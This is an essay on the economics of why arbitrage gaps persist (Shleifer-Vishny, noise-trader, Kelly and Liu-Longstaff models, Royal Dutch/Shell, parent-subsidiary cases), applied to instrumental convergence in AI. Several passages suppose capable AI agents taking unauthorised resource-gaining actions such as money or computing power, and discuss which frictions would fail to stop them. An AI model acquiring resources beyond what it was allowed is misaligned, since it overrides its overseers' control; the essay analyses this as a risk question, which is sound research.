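# Why skilled traders leave arbitrage gains untaken, and whether the same frictions would restrain advanced AI

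## What arbitrage is and why unexploited gains are a puzzle

Arbitrage is buying an asset in one market while selling the same asset, or an equivalent one, at a higher price in another. In its pure form it needs no money and carries no risk, and much of financial theory assumes that traders do it wherever they can. Standard methods for pricing options, for instance, assume that no such opportunities remain. This assumption holds most of the time, but some price gaps have lasted for months or years, including some in large, heavily traded companies that were known to the press. Financial economists have tried to explain why capable people with money available leave these gaps open, in work known as the literature on the limits of arbitrage.

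The explanations matter outside finance because some researchers who study advanced AI rely on a similar argument. They expect a capable AI agent with almost any goal to acquire money, computing power and other useful resources when it can. If skilled traders leave gains untaken for reasons other than stupidity, some of those reasons might also restrain an AI agent. Others might disappear once the agent has more skill or money than any trader, or many copies of itself.

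### A trade in round numbers

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) illustrates the trade with futures contracts, which are agreements to deliver something on a later date at a price set today. Two contracts are for delivery of the same German government bonds on the same day, but one trades in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. If the contracts were identical (the real ones differed a little in trading hours and delivery terms), their prices would break the law of one price, the principle that identical assets sell for identical prices. An arbitrageur, a trader who knows of the gap and trades to profit from its closing, buys the London contract and sells the Frankfurt one. The arbitrageur then uses the bonds received in London to make the delivery in Frankfurt, and keeps 5,000 marks whatever the bonds are worth by then.

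At least one of the two prices must be wrong, meaning that it differs from fundamental value. An asset's fundamental value is what its future payments are worth today, given all available information. If that value is 242,500 marks, the London price is 2,500 marks too low and the Frankfurt price is 2,500 marks too high. Economists call each of these differences a mispricing, and they use the same word for the 5,000-mark gap between the two contracts. The arbitrageur doesn't need to work out the fundamental value, which is why trading equivalent assets against each other is attractive. It is also why economists study these cases so closely, since they can detect a mispricing by comparing two prices but can't prove that a single share is overpriced.

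Both exchanges ask for margin, the trader's own money that a lender or an exchange requires as security for a position. London asks for 3,000 marks and Frankfurt for 3,500. If both prices then move to 242,500 marks, each exchange pays the trader 2,500 marks and returns the margin, so the trader has made 5,000 marks on 6,500 marks of capital. A trader who dealt in the bonds themselves would have to sell short in Frankfurt, which means borrowing a bond from its owner, selling it for 245,000 marks, and later buying an equivalent bond to return, at a lower price if all goes well.

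### Why the gap should not last

Everyone who notices the gap buys in London, which pushes that price up, and sells in Frankfurt, which pushes that price down. They keep trading until the prices are equal and no profit remains. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *The Law of One Price in Financial Markets*, compare this to people picking up $100 bills from the sidewalk, which stays clear without any police force. The prices can meet even if only some traders are able to recognise a gap, as long as those traders control enough money. A free lunch, meaning a gain that seems to cost nothing and carry no risk, should therefore disappear almost as soon as it appears.

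Much of the time, traders do take arbitrage gains. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, point to trading firms that make billions of dollars a year by being the fastest to exploit tiny departures from the law of one price. The efficient markets hypothesis, associated with Eugene Fama, claims both that nobody can beat the market for long and that prices equal true values. Thaler and Imas accept the first claim as roughly right, since most mutual funds do worse than a fund that simply buys every company's shares in proportion to the company's market value, but they reject the second. The textbook argument combines the two claims, because it infers that prices are right from the fact that someone would profit if they were wrong.

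Related assets do not always trade at consistent prices. Under a merger agreement of 1907, shareholders of Royal Dutch received 60 percent of the cash flows of one oil group and shareholders of Shell received 40 percent, so Royal Dutch should have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell. Lamont and Thaler report that the ratio was 30 percent too low in 1981 and more than 15 percent too high in 1996, although nothing obstructed short sales of either share. Franzoni (2026), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, summarises a study by Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford of 82 American cases between 1985 and 2000. In each, a parent company's shares were priced so low relative to those of its subsidiary that the rest of the parent's business had a negative implied value. The gaps took 236 days on average to close, with a range from one day to 2,796. In about 30 percent of the cases, the gap never closed because of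 an event such as a bankruptcy or a takeover. Such gaps still occur. In 2025 Thaler and Imas cited the shares of the chipmaker TSMC, which sold at substantially different prices in Taiwan and New York.

The argument from competition is valid, so at least one of its premises must be false, and at least four of them usually go unstated.

The textbook account of arbitrage treats capital as costless. The textbook arbitrageur collects the profit on the first day and has no net payments to make later, whereas the trader in German bonds has to put up 6,500 marks and wait for the profit.

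It also ignores what happens before the prices meet. Suppose the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 marks while London stays at 240,000. The trade now offers twice the gain, but the Frankfurt exchange demands 5,000 marks from the trader at once. A trader who cannot raise that sum has to close the position at a loss, even if the two prices are certain to meet eventually.

The argument also assumes free access to both markets. Gold should cost the same in London and Zurich, but Lamont and Thaler expect the prices to match exactly only if trading costs nothing and there are no barriers to it. And the argument assumes that the trader knows how the two assets are really related. A slight difference in delivery terms may matter little or may explain the whole price difference.

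Shleifer and Vishny trace one defense of the conclusion that arbitrage closes price gaps to Fama's analysis of the 1960s. In this defense, an enormous number of tiny arbitrageurs each take a minute stake in each of many gaps. None of them runs short of capital or cares about the risk of any one trade, and together they close the gaps completely. Shleifer and Vishny object that small traders lack the necessary knowledge. Only a few specialists have it, and they work with other people's money. Large numbers of skilled AI agents would come closer to Fama's arbitrageurs in knowledge than human traders ever have, but whether each agent would also have its own capital is a separate question.

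### What an open gap can mean

From outside, an observer sees only a price difference that refuses to go away. Quite different facts may lie behind it.

The two assets may not be equivalent, in which case there is no gap to exploit. A closed-end fund, for example, holds a portfolio of shares and issues its own shares, which often trade for less than the portfolio is worth. Part of this discount is reasonable, because the fund's manager takes a fee from the cash flows before they reach the fund's shareholders.

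A price gap can also be real but offer no profitable trade. Lamont and Thaler imagine that Bayer aspirin costs twice as much as an identical store brand because some customers wrongly think it is better. A trader cannot legally sell the store brand in Bayer bottles and has no practical way to sell aspirin short, so the price difference can last as long as customers keep making this mistake.

Most of the literature deals with yet another possibility, in which arbitrageurs do trade, do expect to profit, and still leave the gap open. Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, show how in a model with two assets, A and B. Outside investors insist on buying u units of A whatever the price. Arbitrageurs sell those units short and buy B as a hedge, that is, as a holding whose gains should offset losses on A. They dislike risk, so they add to the position only until the extra expected profit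 no longer makes up for the extra risk. Since they must end up supplying exactly u units, the price of A settles above its expected payoff by

gap = α σ² (1 − ρ²) u

where α measures the arbitrageurs' aversion to risk, σ is the standard deviation of A's payoff, and ρ is the correlation between the payoffs of A and B. Take α σ² = 0.1 and u = 100. Without any hedge (ρ = 0) the gap is 10. With a good but imperfect hedge (ρ = 0.9) it is 1.90, and with a perfect one (ρ = 1) it is zero. In the middle case the arbitrageurs sell all 100 units, expect to earn 190 in total, and have no wish to sell more. The gap of 1.90 is their pay for carrying risk.

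Some traders may therefore be profiting from a gap even while it lasts. In 1923 the investor Benjamin Graham noticed that the chemical company Du Pont had a stock market value no higher than that of its General Motors shares, as though its own large business were worth nothing. Graham bought Du Pont, sold General Motors short, and made money when Du Pont rose.

Risk is only one of the costs that can stop arbitrageurs short. Gromb and Vayanos sort these costs into four classes:

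- **Risk.** The two assets may end up paying different amounts (fundamental risk), or a surge of buying or selling by others may move prices against the trader in the meantime (non-fundamental risk).
- **Short-selling costs.** Borrowing an asset costs a fee, and in the model the price of the dear asset exceeds that of an identical one by exactly this fee.
- **Leverage and margin constraints.** Lenders demand security, which caps the size of a position.
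- **Constraints on equity capital.** Outside investors entrust arbitrageurs with only so much money; in Shleifer and Vishny's model the arbitrageurs' funds are too small to close the gap.

The classes overlap. Risk deters arbitrageurs because a few specialists bear so much of it, and they bear it because they cannot freely share it with outside investors. Gromb and Vayanos argue that arbitrageurs with frictionless access to other people's capital would eliminate mispricings. The list is also incomplete, as its authors acknowledge. It gives little attention to the cost of finding a gap, the need for other traders to act at about the same time, and doubt about whether the gap is real. If Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford are right, that doubt matters a great deal. In Franzoni's summary of their 82 cases, uncertainty about whether the strategy paid at all held back more capital than any other friction.

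### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

The word "efficient" leaves open whose knowledge a price has to match. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls a price efficient relative to an observer who cannot predict its average movement. The same share price can be efficient relative to an amateur and inefficient relative to a company insider, and a superintelligent system might foresee movements that no fund manager can.

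A market is inexploitable when nobody can profit from predicting its prices. Yudkowsky imagines a town in which 20,000 overconfident buyers compete for 10,000 houses. Professional investors may be sure that prices will fall, but they cannot sell a house short, so their knowledge neither earns them anything nor brings the price down. Any investor can buy a house that is too cheap, however, so the town will have many overpriced houses and few bargains.

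Adequacy concerns the rate at which a whole system turns one thing into another, such as research money into years of healthy life. Medical research can miss cheap, obvious cures even when everyone in it works as hard as they can, if researchers compete for citations, funders compete for prestige, and the cures would bring neither. An outsider who spots such a cure may be able to use it at home but have no way to get rich from it.

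These distinctions help clarify what an agent would gain from greater intelligence. A more able agent would find more prices inefficient relative to itself, but its ability would not let it sell houses short. Exploitability also depends on the resource the agent wants. Many professionals compete for every easy dollar, so an agent may find more unexploited gains if it wants something few others are pursuing.

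### The same argument about AI agents

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot that cares only about chess but would still try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and describes them as present "unless explicitly counteracted". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes the usual wording of the thesis, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which says that attaining a convergent goal raises an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Critics dispute how far the thesis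 extends to power. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents would seek power, but thinks it may have limited use for prediction.

The thesis has the same structure as the textbook case against free lunches. If a gain exists, and a capable agent sees it, can reach it and would find it useful whatever its goals, the agent will take it. Money in markets corresponds to resources in the thesis, since a trader can want it for any purpose. Omohundro comes close to drawing this parallel. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles at its own expense, and other agents have an incentive to find such inconsistencies and take its money. This is arbitrage against preferences instead of prices. Omohundro adds a limit familiar from the study of mispricing, which is that competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently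 exploiting.

The two arguments predict different things. The argument about markets predicts prices, and it requires only that someone take the gain. Instrumental convergence predicts what a given agent will do. Some evidence from finance therefore applies to AI better than other evidence. A price gap that stays open for 236 days shows that traders as a group took too little to close it, but shows almost nothing about whether each trader took what it could. The difference matters for any resource-gaining action, meaning an action by which an agent obtains money, computing power, access or other means useful for many goals, because an agent that stops after taking part of an unauthorised gain has still taken that part. Frictions that only keep price gaps open are therefore less reassuring than frictions that keep traders out altogether.

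### What it means for a friction to scale

A friction is anything that prevents or shrinks an otherwise profitable trade or action. It scales if it still restrains an agent as the agent's ability, capital and number of copies grow. We can test this by changing the agent's circumstances one at a time and checking whether the friction still restrains it. The most important circumstances to vary are the agent's ability, its own capital, its number of copies and its time horizon.

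Shleifer and Vishny observe that in the German bond trade, an arbitrageur with enough capital of its own to meet every demand from the exchange makes money with certainty, so margin calls do not restrain an agent that is rich enough. Ability helps a trader spot the price gap and read the delivery terms, but it does not help if the exchange refuses to admit the trader.

The effect of copying an AI trader is harder to judge because it depends on whether each copy bears its own losses. In Gromb and Vayanos's model, ten times as many arbitrageurs, each as cautious as before and bearing its own losses, would cut the gap from 1.90 to 0.19. Ten copies that draw on one account don't add this capacity to bear losses. If they also share a mistaken belief about the asset's value, they all make the same mistake.

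A trader with a long time horizon has less to fear from price swings along the way. Gromb and Vayanos discuss a model by De Long and colleagues in which an asset worth exactly one dollar can trade at a fluctuating price because every arbitrageur has to sell after a single period. Arbitrageurs who lived forever would buy the asset, hold it, and enforce the law of one price. But Gromb and Vayanos also treat short horizons as a stand-in for financial constraints, so patience and capital tend to go together for human traders. An AI agent that expects its developers to replace it within months, however, has a short horizon no matter how much money it controls.

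A friction can weaken along one of these dimensions but not the others, and some frictions hardly weaken along any. For example, a law that bars foreigners from buying a country's shares restrains a rich, able and patient foreign trader as much as any other, provided the trader obeys it.

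## The risk that a gap widens before it closes

A trader who correctly identifies a mispricing can still lose money, because the price may move further from fundamental value before it comes back, as the Frankfurt price did in the German bond example. This does no lasting harm to a trader who can wait, but it can ruin one who has to sell in the meantime.

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) built the standard model of this risk in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*. They were answering Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama, who had argued that traders who misjudge value lose money to better-informed ones and eventually leave the market. The model leaves out most of the usual obstacles to arbitrage. Everyone knows what each asset will pay, and anyone can sell short without a fee.

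### Two assets with the same payments

A safe asset and an unsafe asset pay the same fixed dividend, r, every period forever. People can turn a unit of the safe asset into a unit of goods and back whenever they like, which holds its price at one. The supply of the unsafe asset is fixed at one unit, so its price depends on what buyers will pay. Its fundamental value is also one, because its dividends are the same.

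Each person in the model lives for two periods. The young divide their savings between the two assets, and the old sell everything to the next generation and spend the money. A fraction μ of each generation are noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to fundamental value. Here, they misjudge the price at which they will later sell. Their error, m, varies randomly from one generation to the next around an average of m*, with variance σ². A positive error means they are too optimistic.

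The others are arbitrageurs. They know exactly how wrong the noise traders are today, but not how wrong the next generation will be, and that generation will be their buyers. Both groups dislike risk to a degree γ, and an arbitrageur buys

holding = [r + expected next price − (1 + r) × price today] / (2γ × variance of next price)

The top line is the expected gain over the safe asset. Noise traders follow the same rule but add their error m to the top line. Since all the holdings must add up to one unit, and since prices follow the same pattern in every generation, the price works out as

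p = 1 + μ(m − m*)/(1 + r) + μm*/r − 2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²]

The first term in the price equation is fundamental value. The second moves the price with the noise traders' current mood and is zero when their mood is average. The third captures their average mood. A small lasting bias has a large effect here, because every future generation will share it. The fourth, which De Long and colleagues call the heart of the model, is a discount that buyers demand because they will have to sell at an unpredictable price. It depends on how much the noise traders' mood varies, so it would remain even if they were right on average.

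Suppose that r is 5 percent, half the investors are noise traders, γ is 0.5, m* is 0.01 and the standard deviation of the noise traders' mood, σ, is 0.2. Average optimism then adds 0.10 to the price and the discount for risk subtracts 0.18, so the price averages 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.095. If the noise traders' mood falls one standard deviation below its average, the price drops to 0.82.

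An arbitrageur who buys at 0.82 collects a dividend of 0.05 and expects to sell at 0.92, which gives an expected gain of 0.10 over what the same money would have earned in the safe asset. But there is about one chance in seven that the noise traders will be gloomy enough at the time of sale to leave the arbitrageur worse off than with the safe asset. Each arbitrageur stops after buying about 11.5 units at this price, compared with the average investor's holding of one, and the price stays 18 percent below fundamental value.

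### What the result depends on

The risk would not matter to someone who never had to sell. They could borrow 0.82 at 5 percent, buy the asset, pay about 4.1 cents a year in interest and collect 5 cents in dividends. They would keep almost a cent a year whatever happened to the price, as long as the lender never asked for the money back. Buyers like this would push the price up to one.

De Long and colleagues find that noise trader risk is an important deterrent to arbitrage only if noise traders' moods last about as long as the arbitrageurs' horizon, or longer. The investors in their model live for only two periods. These short lives represent institutions such as frequent reviews of fund managers, which can make a long-lived person care about next quarter's price.

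Risk aversion matters just as much, although this is a little hard to see in the formula because both groups have the same γ. If the arbitrageurs alone become ten times as tolerant of risk, solving the model again gives an average price of about 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.017. The remaining error comes mostly from the noise traders' optimism. If the arbitrageurs didn't mind risk at all, they would buy or sell without limit at any price other than one, so the price would have to be one.

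The result also depends on assumptions that have little to do with psychology. Gromb and Vayanos report that Loewenstein and Willard showed the two assets would sell for the same price if the model let the interest rate adjust, ruled out negative prices, or limited borrowing. Gromb and Vayanos conclude that the model may not prove that identical assets can sell at different prices, but that its broader point about risk still holds. This seems fair, since an arbitrageur with a deadline faces the same problem whether or not noise traders caused the gap.

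In the model, contrary to Friedman's argument, noise traders can sometimes earn more on average than arbitrageurs. Moderately optimistic noise traders hold more of the unsafe asset, so they collect more of the reward for bearing a risk that they create. They don't earn more in the numerical case above, because buying at high prices costs them too much. Even when they do earn more, they take on so much extra risk that an arbitrageur would not want to trade places with them.

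Closed-end funds provide some evidence for the model. A fund's shares pay nearly the same dividends as the portfolio it owns, so the shares resemble the model's unsafe asset and the portfolio resembles the safe one. De Long and colleagues argue that fund shares sell at a discount to the portfolio's value because the discount may widen. This would explain why the discounts on different funds rise and fall together. It would also explain why a discount shrinks when a fund announces that shareholders can redeem their shares for the value of the portfolio, since traders then have a date by which they can sell at full value. Management fees, a rival explanation for the discounts, cannot explain why some funds sell for more than their portfolios are worth.

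De Long and colleagues also trace how the economist Burton Malkiel changed his advice across editions of *A Random Walk Down Wall Street*. In 1973 Malkiel recommended closed-end funds at discounts of 20 to 30 percent, but warned that the investment would disappoint if the discount widened. A later edition dropped the recommendation, although many funds still sold at a discount, and the next edition restored it after discounts had grown. Malkiel therefore thought a small discount did not compensate investors for the risk that it would widen.

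### Royal Dutch and Shell

The shares of Royal Dutch and Shell closely resemble the model's two assets. Nothing required their prices to match the 60:40 split of cash flows by any particular date, and the large deviations in 1981 and 1996 went in opposite directions.

A trader might buy $100 of Royal Dutch and sell $100 of Shell short when Royal Dutch is 10 percent too cheap relative to Shell. If Shell's price stays the same and the gap widens to 30 percent, the Royal Dutch shares are worth about $78. The trader has lost $22, even though the position was correct under the terms of the merger agreement. The position still earns some income, because cheap Royal Dutch shares pay more in dividends per dollar than the trader owes to the lender of the Shell shares. At a 30 percent gap, a dollar of Royal Dutch earns 43 percent more in dividends than a dollar of Shell, before taxes. A patient trader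 could hold the position and collect that difference, but one whose employer reviews results every quarter would soon have to explain the $22 loss.

Kenneth Froot and Emil Dabora studied this pair and other twin companies in 1999, and found that the relative price of twin shares moved with the stock markets where each share mainly traded. When the American market rose relative to the British one, Royal Dutch tended to gain on Shell. The way the two companies divide their cash does not depend on national market movements, so this pattern fits the idea that local investors' mood moves prices. Froot and Dabora considered several other explanations, and found that differences in how countries tax investors could explain some of the pattern but not all.

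### Gaps that never closed

In the noise-trader model, the two assets always remain equivalent. Real arbitrageurs also face the risk that an event will break the link between two assets before their prices converge. *Limited Arbitrage in Equity Markets* (Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford, 2002) measured how often this happened in 82 American cases, including that of 3Com and its subsidiary Palm.

They used two definitions of a gap. The strict one required the parent company's stake in its subsidiary to be worth more than all of the parent's own shares, and 70 pairs met it. By the end of 2000, 66 of these cases had ended, 18 of them (27 percent) without the gap ever closing. The looser definition also counted the book value of the parent's other assets, net of its debts, which produced the full 82 cases. Of the 77 that had ended, 27 (35 percent) ended with the gap still open.

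Takeovers caused 14 of the 18 failures under the strict definition. In the other four, the parent was delisted. Some parents had pledged their shares in the subsidiary as security for loans they could not repay, so the lenders took those shares, which were the asset that had made the parent look cheap.

A takeover bid can widen a gap suddenly. In November 1999, for example, Cordant Technologies owned most of Howmet International, and Cordant's total market value was less than the value of its Howmet stake. An arbitrageur could buy Cordant shares and sell Howmet short. Cordant then offered to buy the remaining Howmet shares at a price well above the market, Howmet's shares jumped, and an arbitrageur holding this position lost 25 percent in a day. Howmet's board later rejected the offer, and another company bid for both firms. A trader with enough money and nerve to keep the position would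 have made 35 percent in about four months.

Even gaps that did close could be poor investments, because nobody knew how long they would take to close. Under the strict definition, the median trade lasted 92 days and the average was 236. Mitchell and colleagues calculate that a trade with an annualized return of 47 percent over 92 days would return only 14 percent a year if it lasted as long as the trade at the 75th percentile. In roughly 10 percent of the cases that ended well, the trader would have earned more from riskless securities.

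The worst widening in their sample involved Creative Computers and its online auction subsidiary Ubid. On December 9, 1998, the market price of Creative Computers implied that everything it owned apart from Ubid was worth minus $28 million. Two weeks later the figure was minus $766 million. Prices then converged, and in June 1999 Creative Computers distributed the Ubid shares as it had promised. An arbitrageur who had borrowed as much as the rules allowed would still have lost 99 percent, because brokers would have forced the sale of most of the position before prices turned.

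In these cases, people who made mistakes lost money, as Friedman expected, but not fast enough to keep prices right. The arbitrageurs' average profits came from people who had bought overpriced shares in the subsidiaries, and a portfolio of those shares did reliably badly. Later traders have not eliminated these opportunities. Anderson and Jansen (2025), in *Law of One Price Violation in Parent-Subsidiary Relations*, used hand-collected data to correct errors in the standard database, and found that such gaps persist in the United States and that traders can profit from them.

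### How much to bet

A trader who knows that a bet is favourable still has to decide how much to put into it. John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, published the best-known rule in 1956. For a bet that wins with probability p and pays b dollars for each dollar staked, the rule is to stake

f = p − (1 − p)/b

where f is a fraction of the bettor's wealth. This is the stake that makes the average logarithm of wealth as large as possible, and so makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets.

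If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a bettor wins a dollar for each dollar staked on heads, the formula gives a stake of 0.6 − 0.4, or 20 percent of wealth. At that stake, wealth grows by about 2 percent per toss in the long run. Doubling the stake to 40 percent raises the expected profit on the next toss, but wealth then shrinks by about 0.2 percent per toss in the long run, because recovering from a 40 percent loss takes a gain of more than 40 percent. Staking everything on every toss gives the highest expected profit but leaves only a 0.6 percent chance of having any money after ten tosses.

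The coin can lose, whereas an ideal arbitrage cannot, so one might expect the rule to recommend the largest possible position in an arbitrage. Liu and Longstaff (2000), in *Losing Money on Arbitrages*, show that it often does not. Their investor also wants the average logarithm of final wealth to be as high as possible. Two bonds with identical payments sell for, say, 100 and 101, and the gap between them is certain to be zero at a known date T. Until then it moves randomly, with volatility σ and a pull towards zero that becomes stronger as the date approaches. A lender requires a margin of λ for each pair of bonds, so an investor with wealth W can hold at most W/λ pairs. The best position is

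pairs held = W × gap × [r + k/(T − t)] / σ², up to the maximum of W/λ

where t is today's date and k sets the strength of the pull. The bracket multiplied by the gap is the gain that the investor expects per year on each pair, including interest on the cash that the trade brings in. Dividing this by the variance σ² gives the equivalent of Kelly's rule for a price that moves continuously.

Suppose that W is 100, λ, k and σ are all 1, r is 6 percent, and a year remains. If the gap is 0.5, the investor should hold only 53 pairs, although the lender would allow 100 and the trade is certain to make a profit if the investor can hold it to the end. With six months left and the same gap, the pull is strong enough to justify holding the maximum.

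Liu and Longstaff explain this caution by noting that an investor who puts everything into a small gap may have little wealth left when a large one appears, which is when each dollar would earn the most. In their simulations, an investor who followed the best strategy fell below the starting amount at some point on more than 96 percent of paths in most settings. On some paths, the investor lost over 75 percent of their wealth in the first quarter of the period. Such losses occurred even in settings where the final result was certain to beat riskless securities. Liu and Longstaff suggest that the real problem in the hedge fund crisis of 1998, which nearly destroyed Long-Term Capital Management, may have been unrealistic expectations about how arbitrage performs before the gap closes.

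The investor can always do at least as well as riskless securities by waiting for a large gap and then taking the maximum position, but chooses a riskier strategy instead. When the pull towards zero is strong (k above 1), this riskier strategy can even end with less money than it started with. The investor still prefers it because the safe strategy trades too rarely and earns less on average. A trader may therefore pass up a riskless gain because a risky use of the same money is more attractive.

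### Spreading the risk over many gaps

If gaps widen and close independently of each other, any one gap should pose little risk to a trader who holds many positions, because unexpected gains on some will roughly offset losses on others. Economists call risk specific to a single asset idiosyncratic. In standard theory, bearing it earns no reward because investors can remove it by diversifying.

De Long and colleagues accept this objection for noise traders whose mistakes about different assets are unrelated. Their model depends on moods that affect much of the market at once, and such moods do occur. The discounts on closed-end funds tend to move together, and in Mitchell and colleagues' data 11 of 15 open gaps widened within the same three weeks in late 1999. A trader who had spread money across all 15 would have had paper losses on most of them at once.

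Shleifer and Vishny reply instead that arbitrage specialists hold too few positions to spread the risk. Pontiff (2006), in *Costly arbitrage and the myth of idiosyncratic risk*, calls this explanation a myth but agrees that idiosyncratic risk matters. In Pontiff's reading of the literature, it is the largest single cost arbitrageurs face, and it would be a cost even if they had many projects to choose from.

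In the noise-trader model, the best position in a gap that is independent of all others is the expected gain divided by the variance and by the trader's aversion to risk. This position doesn't depend on the number of other gaps, so a trader who finds a hundred such gaps instead of one earns a hundred times as much but puts no more money into each. Closing a particular gap takes more traders to share it, or traders who are less averse to risk. Diversification may eventually attract those traders, because it makes arbitrage a better business.

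For the parent and subsidiary cases, Mitchell and colleagues largely agree with the objection. Their arbitrage portfolio did well when the stock market did badly, and the best mix over the period was 36 percent in the arbitrage portfolio and 64 percent in the market. They conclude that the risks of widening and of failure are serious for a specialist but less so for the funds that would probably make these trades, which also hold other investments. Their evidence therefore gives only limited support to the idea that price risk alone kept those gaps open.

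### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Sometimes a trader's horizon ends because money stops being useful. A dispute about interest rates and AI depends on this possibility. In early 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in an essay, *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient markets hypothesis), that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades. People would have less reason to save if they expected AI to make them much richer or to kill them. Either belief should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, but long-term real rates were low.

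In a standard formula, the real interest rate is the sum of people's impatience, the yearly chance of extinction, and expected consumption growth multiplied by a factor for how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With impatience of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent, a factor of one and no extinction risk, the rate is 3 percent. Raising growth to 20 percent would make it 21 percent, while keeping growth at 2 percent and adding a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction would make it 8 percent. These increases are large enough that they should be visible in market rates if traders took either prospect seriously.

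Suppose, however, that only a few traders foresee transformative AI. They could sell long-term bonds short, since bond prices fall when rates rise. A bond with a single payment in 30 years loses 58 percent of its price if its yield rises from 2 to 5 percent. The trader collects this gain only if other people change their minds while money is still useful. If they first become more sceptical and the yield falls to 1 percent, the bond's price rises by 34 percent and the trader needs more money to keep the position open. If they change their minds only when the AI arrives, the trader may be dead, or living amid such abundance that the profit makes little difference.

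The trader could instead borrow and spend the money now, which brings the benefit forward. But lenders limit how much anyone can borrow without collateral, and the trader still owes the debt if the forecast is wrong. A few people spending early would hardly move interest rates in a large economy.

The argument of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish does not depend entirely on such traders. If most savers expected transformative AI, they would save less, which would raise interest rates without any arbitrage. Low rates in 2023 were therefore good evidence that most savers did not expect transformative AI, but weaker evidence that no well-informed minority did, because such a minority would have had no dependable way to profit from being right.

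### Patience, reserves and tolerance for risk

A long horizon removes most of the risk in the noise-trader model. An AI agent that expected to keep control of a Royal Dutch position for decades would collect the extra dividends and could ignore the price.

Large reserves protect a trader from forced sales but lower the return on its capital. When Mitchell and colleagues gave their arbitrageur enough spare capital to survive every widening in the sample, the average return was barely above that of riskless securities. An agent with idle money might accept that return, but one that could earn more by buying computing power would not. More capital therefore weakens the friction only if the agent has no better use for it. Under Kelly's rule, an agent with a thousand times the wealth also makes bets a thousand times as large, which would be too big for most of the gaps in that sample.

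An agent that cared only about its expected wealth would bet much more heavily than it would under Kelly's rule. Liu and Longstaff suspect that such an agent would do best by taking close to the maximum position at all times. It would earn more on average but suffer much worse losses. If many copies of the agent had separate accounts and made independent bets, a few would succeed spectacularly and many would fail. A developer who kept only the most profitable copies might be selecting for recklessness. De Long and colleagues describe a similar process among human investors, in which noise traders survive because newcomers imitate whichever strategy has recently earned more, without allowing for its risk.

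In these models, traders who fear a wider gap take smaller positions, but they seldom take none. Liu and Longstaff's investor always holds some pairs when there is a gap, and the arbitrageurs in the noise-trader model buy whenever they expect a gain over the safe asset. If an AI agent weighed an unauthorised gain in the same way, it might take less because of this kind of risk, but it probably wouldn't leave the gain alone.

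When a gap ended in a takeover or a lender seizing the subsidiary's shares, there was no longer any reason for the prices to meet, so neither patience nor reserves would have helped the trader. An agent can't wait this risk out either, but it can spread it over many unrelated trades. If the agent is indifferent to risk, a 27 percent chance of failure lowers the average gain, but the trade is still worth making as long as that average is positive.

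## Capital that is withdrawn when the gap is widest

Most arbitrageurs trade with other people's money, and those people decide how long to wait for a gap to close. They see the losses but often don't understand the trade. If they take their money back when the gap widens, the arbitrageur has to close the trade just when its expected profit is highest. Shleifer and Vishny call this performance-based arbitrage, because the money an arbitrageur controls depends on past results instead of expected future ones.

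### A model with three periods

Shleifer and Vishny's model has a single asset, worth V. Arbitrageurs know this value, but the people who invest with them do not. In periods 1 and 2, noise traders may be too pessimistic about the asset. In period 3 everyone learns its value and the price equals V, so an arbitrageur who buys below V and holds until then is certain to profit.

Noise traders spend V − S on the asset, where S measures their pessimism. Since only one unit is for sale, the price equals the total amount of money that people spend on it. If arbitrageurs spend D1 in period 1 and all their remaining funds, F2, in period 2, the prices are

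p1 = V − S1 + D1

p2 = V − S2 + F2

Arbitrageurs start with funds of F1, and in period 2 they have

F2 = F1 − aD1(1 − p2/p1)

Here, D1(1 − p2/p1) is the loss on the first period's purchase, and *a* measures how strongly investors react to it. If *a* is 1, the arbitrageurs lose only that amount. If *a* is 1.2, each dollar of losses reduces their funds by $1.20, because investors also withdraw 20 cents.

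Suppose that V = 1, F1 = 0.2, a = 1.2, S1 = 0.3 and S2 = 0.4, and that arbitrageurs invest everything in period 1. The price is then 0.9. When pessimism deepens in period 2, a lower price shrinks the arbitrageurs' funds, and smaller funds lower the price further. Solving the two equations gives a price of about 0.764 and funds of about 0.164. The gap between price and value has more than doubled, from 0.1 to 0.236, while the money available to close it has shrunk by 18 percent. Anyone who could buy at this price would earn a riskless 31 percent by period 3, but the arbitrageurs are selling about 4 percent of their holdings.

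Most of the damage in this example comes from the loss itself. If arbitrageurs could always restore their funds to 0.2, the price in period 2 would be 0.8. If they bore the loss but suffered no withdrawals, it would be 0.771, so withdrawals account only for the further fall to 0.764. Withdrawals matter much more when investors react more strongly to losses. When a is 2, the price falls to 0.72 and the arbitrageurs sell a quarter of their holding. When a is 3, they lose all their funds and the price falls to 0.6, the same as it would be without arbitrageurs.

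Arbitrageurs who foresee this danger may hold back some cash. In the example, they do this when the probability of deeper pessimism is above about 0.35. At a probability of 0.5, they invest only 0.174 in period 1, so the first price is 0.874 instead of 0.9. The gap is wider from the start because it might widen later, when arbitrageurs would have less money to exploit it.

### Why investors leave

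Investors may withdraw money from a trader whose opportunities have just improved because they can't see those opportunities. They see a loss, which may come from chance, a temporary widening of the gap or a manager who isn't very good.

Suppose that half of all managers are skilled. A skilled manager earns 10 percent a year on average and loses money one year in five. An unskilled manager earns nothing on average and loses money one year in two. An investor who picks a manager at random expects to earn 5 percent, which beats an index fund that pays 4. After a losing year, the chance that this manager is skilled drops from 50 to 29 percent. Even if the wider gap raises a skilled manager's expected return to 13 percent, the investor can expect only 3.7 percent, so moving to the index fund is sensible.

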